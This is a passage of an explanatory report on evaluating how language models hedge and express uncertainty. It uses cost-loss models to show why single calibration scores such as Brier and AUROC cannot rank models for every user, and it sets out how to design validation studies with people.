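The calculation assumes that checking always finds the error and lets the user correct it. If a check catches only a share s of errors, the threshold rises from c/L to c/(sL). With s at 80%, the hedges would change the best action only for users whose c/L is between 0.32 and 0.51. For a user whose c/L is 0.5, the saving would shrink from 0.024L to 0.002L.

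It also assumes that users know how often each kind of answer is wrong. Someone who thinks unhedged answers are nearly always right will accept them even when a mistake would have serious consequences. The table therefore shows the most that users could gain from the hedges.

Real costs may not stay fixed either. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds penalties for losses that build on each other and for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms. More than a third of the hedges in the study by Sadi and colleagues were on right answers, so a user who checked every hedged answer might eventually stop checking. The model also assumes that costs can be expressed as numbers and that users care only about their average cost, which is unrealistic when an error could be catastrophic.

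### Why one score can't rank models for everyone

Suppose Models J and K each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong. J hedges 10 answers, 9 of them wrong, and K hedges 50, 19 of them wrong. The table shows each user's lowest total loss, in units of L.

| c/L | Cost with J | Cost with K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.10 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.25 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.50 | 16.0 | 20.0 |

K suits a user for whom checking an answer is a small burden compared with a mistake, because only one of its unhedged answers is wrong. If checking is a relatively large burden, J is more suitable because its few hedges are nearly always justified.

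The standard scores also rank these two models differently. If each model stated a confidence equal to its accuracy on hedged and unhedged answers, both would have a calibration error of zero, but J would have the better Brier score (0.106 against 0.128) and K the better AUROC (0.78 against 0.72). Richardson reports the same kind of conflict in weather forecasting. One set of ten-day forecasts had substantial skill through day ten on a measure based on AUROC, but none after day eight on a measure based on the Brier score.

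This is because each score weights users differently. For users whose c/L values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the Brier score is twice the average extra cost compared with perfect warnings. It therefore counts users with a c/L of 0.9 as much as those with 0.05, although the real examples Richardson found were all at the low end.

A forecast can improve in ways that matter to cautious users while its Brier score barely changes. Weather centres run a forecast many times with slightly different starting conditions. Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* explains that the Brier skill score changes little beyond 30 to 50 runs. Users with low cost-loss ratios can still gain significantly from many more runs.

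One model is better for every user only in special cases. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a test from the statistician David Blackwell. If two sets of calibrated probabilities have the same average, and one set is a more spread-out version of the other, no user does worse with the more spread-out set. Model B in the earlier calibration example passes this test against Model A, which gave every answer 60%. Neither J nor K passes against the other, because K has the group of answers with the lowest error rate and J has the group with the highest.

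### Reporting a range of costs

Evaluators can deal with much of this problem by reporting results for a range of error penalties. Medical researchers do this with *Decision curve analysis*, which plots a prediction model's net benefit across the risk levels at which a doctor or patient might reasonably choose treatment. In one comparison of two prostate cancer models, the one with the better AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated. Those two facts alone couldn't show which model a doctor should use, but net benefit accounts for both.

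Flores and colleagues propose versions of the Brier and logarithmic scores that average only over a plausible range of costs. This answers the objection that the ordinary Brier score includes cost ratios no clinician would consider. If an evaluator knows that users' c/L is between 0.05 and 0.20, a single number is enough, because K is the better model throughout that range. If the range is 0.05 to 0.50, the evaluator should publish the whole curve, because the better model changes at 0.25.

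Users of a general chatbot may differ widely in how much a wrong answer harms them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains models with a penalty for wrong answers and suggests 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help, which correspond to answering only above 99% and 50% confidence, respectively. The same chatbot might get both kinds of question, so an evaluator would need to report results by type of use as well as by penalty.

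### The objection to current benchmarks

The cost model needs error rates from the kinds of questions users ask, and common benchmarks may not provide them. Devic and colleagues reviewed uncertainty methods and found three faults in how researchers test them.

**Unrealistic benchmarks.** They judged 22 benchmarks by whether each is meaningfully connected to a real task, contains realistic inputs, is hard for people, and covers decisions that could have bad consequences. Only six were meaningfully connected to a real task. Only two met the first three criteria, and none met the fourth. Those two both consist of real Google searches. GSM8K, one of the most popular benchmarks, consists of school mathematics problems that most adults can solve without a model. TriviaQA's questions are the kind people mostly face in quizzes, where they couldn't use a chatbot anyway.

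Almost none of the benchmarks deliberately include uncertainty that doesn't come from missing knowledge. More recent results from *Why Don't You Know?* suggest that this omission can affect which method looks best. For Llama 3.1 8B, Semantic Density had the highest AUROC (0.872) when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty. Different methods came first when the test also included questions with several valid answers, and when it included both those and ambiguous questions.

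Most of the papers report measures such as ECE or the Brier score without testing whether better scores lead people to make better decisions. Devic and colleagues cite experiments with older prediction systems in which people did better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. They recommend comparing people who see a model's uncertainty with people who see only its answers and with people who have no model.

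The third fault is the most serious for a developer who wants to claim that a score reflects user benefit. But much of the evidence that calibration can fail to help comes from systems that output a number or a category, whereas language models can also give reasons and sources. The review makes a good case that researchers haven't established a link to user benefit, but it doesn't show that no link exists. It also leaves out systems that act without a human decision-maker. For those systems, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) identifies a similar gap in research on confidence, which rarely tests whether models use their confidence to choose actions when the stakes change.

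### What calibration scores are still good for

An evaluator using a simple calibration score can test a model on thousands of questions overnight, repeat the test for every new model and compare the results with last year's. An experiment with people takes much longer, and developers may have withdrawn the model by the time the results come out.

Calibration also makes the cost model usable. If a language model gives an answer a 10% chance of being wrong, a user can compare that figure with their own c/L, but the comparison is useful only if the figure is about right. Richardson recommends giving users calibrated forecasts so that each user can apply their own threshold without the forecaster having to know it.

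*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a system that can accept an answer, reject it or send it for an expensive check. It shows that the best policy sets two thresholds on the score from a cheap check. The system accepts answers above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest for the expensive check. The value of the cheap check depends on its calibration and its sharpness, meaning how far its scores are from the uninformative middle.

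Another defence is that poor calibration makes other problems worse. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) accepts that calibration can't stop a model from making up rare facts, but points out that a miscalibrated model may also make them up, with no reliable signal that it is doing so.

Devic and colleagues argue against leaving studies with people until after simple metrics are developed, because early metrics can set a field on the wrong course. Researchers spent years on technical work on explaining AI decisions before studies showed that explanations sometimes make people's decisions worse. The paper also argues that failed systems cost more than studies with people. Its example is a sepsis detection tool that performed so poorly in hospitals that staff tried to keep it out of their decisions.

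A reasonable compromise is to use calibration scores to find large failures and track changes between models, but to claim that a score benefits users only if it has passed a test with them. Text-generation researchers have run such tests. Devic and colleagues note that ROUGE, an automatic score for summaries, gained credibility because it correlated with human judgments. BLEU, a similar score for translations, sometimes correlated poorly with human judgments, and researchers developed alternatives.

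### How to run a validation study

Measurement theory, which came largely from psychological and educational testing, distinguishes several kinds of evidence that a score is valid. A test has *content validity* if it covers what it is supposed to measure, *convergent validity* if its results agree with other measures of the same thing, and *predictive validity* if its results forecast an outcome people care about. The mislabelled clarification requests in the study by Sadi and colleagues showed that agreement between raters establishes none of these.

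| Kind of validity | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|
| Content | Tasks sampled from real use, including ambiguous questions and unsettled outcomes |
| Convergent | Several scores for the same replies, such as two estimates of faithfulness |
| Predictive | Users' costs on tasks and models that played no part in choosing the score |

The study needs several models, each with several wordings with known scores. Each model's answers should stay the same across its wordings. Otherwise, accurate answers could lead to good decisions even if the hedges were useless.

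The study should include two controls, one version with no hedges and one that hedges every answer. The first shows how well people do with the answers alone. The second shows how much of any benefit comes from general caution, since even random hedges improved people's decisions in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues. If a score ranks the version that hedges every answer near the top, people should do well with that version, and the study can test whether they do.

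**Tasks and users.** Participants should work on tasks like their own, with the tools they normally use to check answers. They should also differ in expertise. When Mei and colleagues asked 12 regular chatbot users to mark doubtful passages in long answers, those who knew little about a topic tended to doubt the whole text, while those with partial knowledge noticed specific conflicts. A hedge that helps a beginner decide what to check might therefore give an expert no new information.

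The evaluator can use points to vary the stakes. If participants lose 2 points for each check, some could lose 40 points for an uncorrected error and others 4, so c/L would be 0.05 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. Points are a weak substitute for real consequences, so including professionals working on realistic cases would also help.

Participants shouldn't learn which answers were right until they finish, because that knowledge would replace what they had inferred from the hedges. A second stage could give feedback after each task to test whether people learn what the hedges mean or begin to ignore them after seeing hedged answers turn out to be correct.

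The main outcome should be each participant's total loss from checks and uncorrected errors, compared with the loss under the no-hedge version of the same model. Satisfaction and trust are worth recording separately, since people may refuse to use a system even when it helps them.

The evaluator should choose the score and publish the predictions before collecting data on new tasks and models. The number of wordings tested matters as much as the number of people. With four wordings, a useless score has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them correctly, however many people take part. With eight, the chance is about 1 in 40,000. A score might also predict losses for users at 0.05 but not for users at 0.5, and it would then be valid only for the first group.

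### The closest existing studies

None of the experiments described so far has all of these parts. The experiment by Poelitz and colleagues comes fairly close, because they changed the hedges while keeping the same moves and hid which moves were right. Their results allow a rough version of the validation test. The score, warning recall minus the false-alarm rate, was zero for descriptions without hedges, roughly 8 points with the model's own hedges and about 50 points with the experimenters' hedges. It correctly predicted that the acceptance gap would be largest with the experimenters' hedges. It ranked the other two versions in the wrong order, but the difference between those two could be due to chance. Three versions are also far too few to validate or reject a score.

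*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* tested people on new cases, although it used an image classifier instead of a language model. In this preregistered experiment, 300 beginners estimated the probability that images showed cancerous white blood cells, first practising with a classifier that was right 94% of the time and then judging new images without it. During practice, one group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. A second group saw a recalibrated version with more extreme probabilities, and a third saw only yes-or-no predictions.

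Only the group that had seen the original, badly calibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error (the miscalibration term of the Brier score) fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors hardly changed. Accuracy rose slightly in all three groups, by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, with no clear difference between them. The first group seems to have learned from its cautious display to give less extreme probabilities, which suited beginners who were right only about 70% of the time.

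A calibration score for the classifier would have ranked the recalibrated display above the one that taught people best. But the experiment measured what people learned for later use, so the recalibrated display could still be better for someone who has the classifier's help when deciding.
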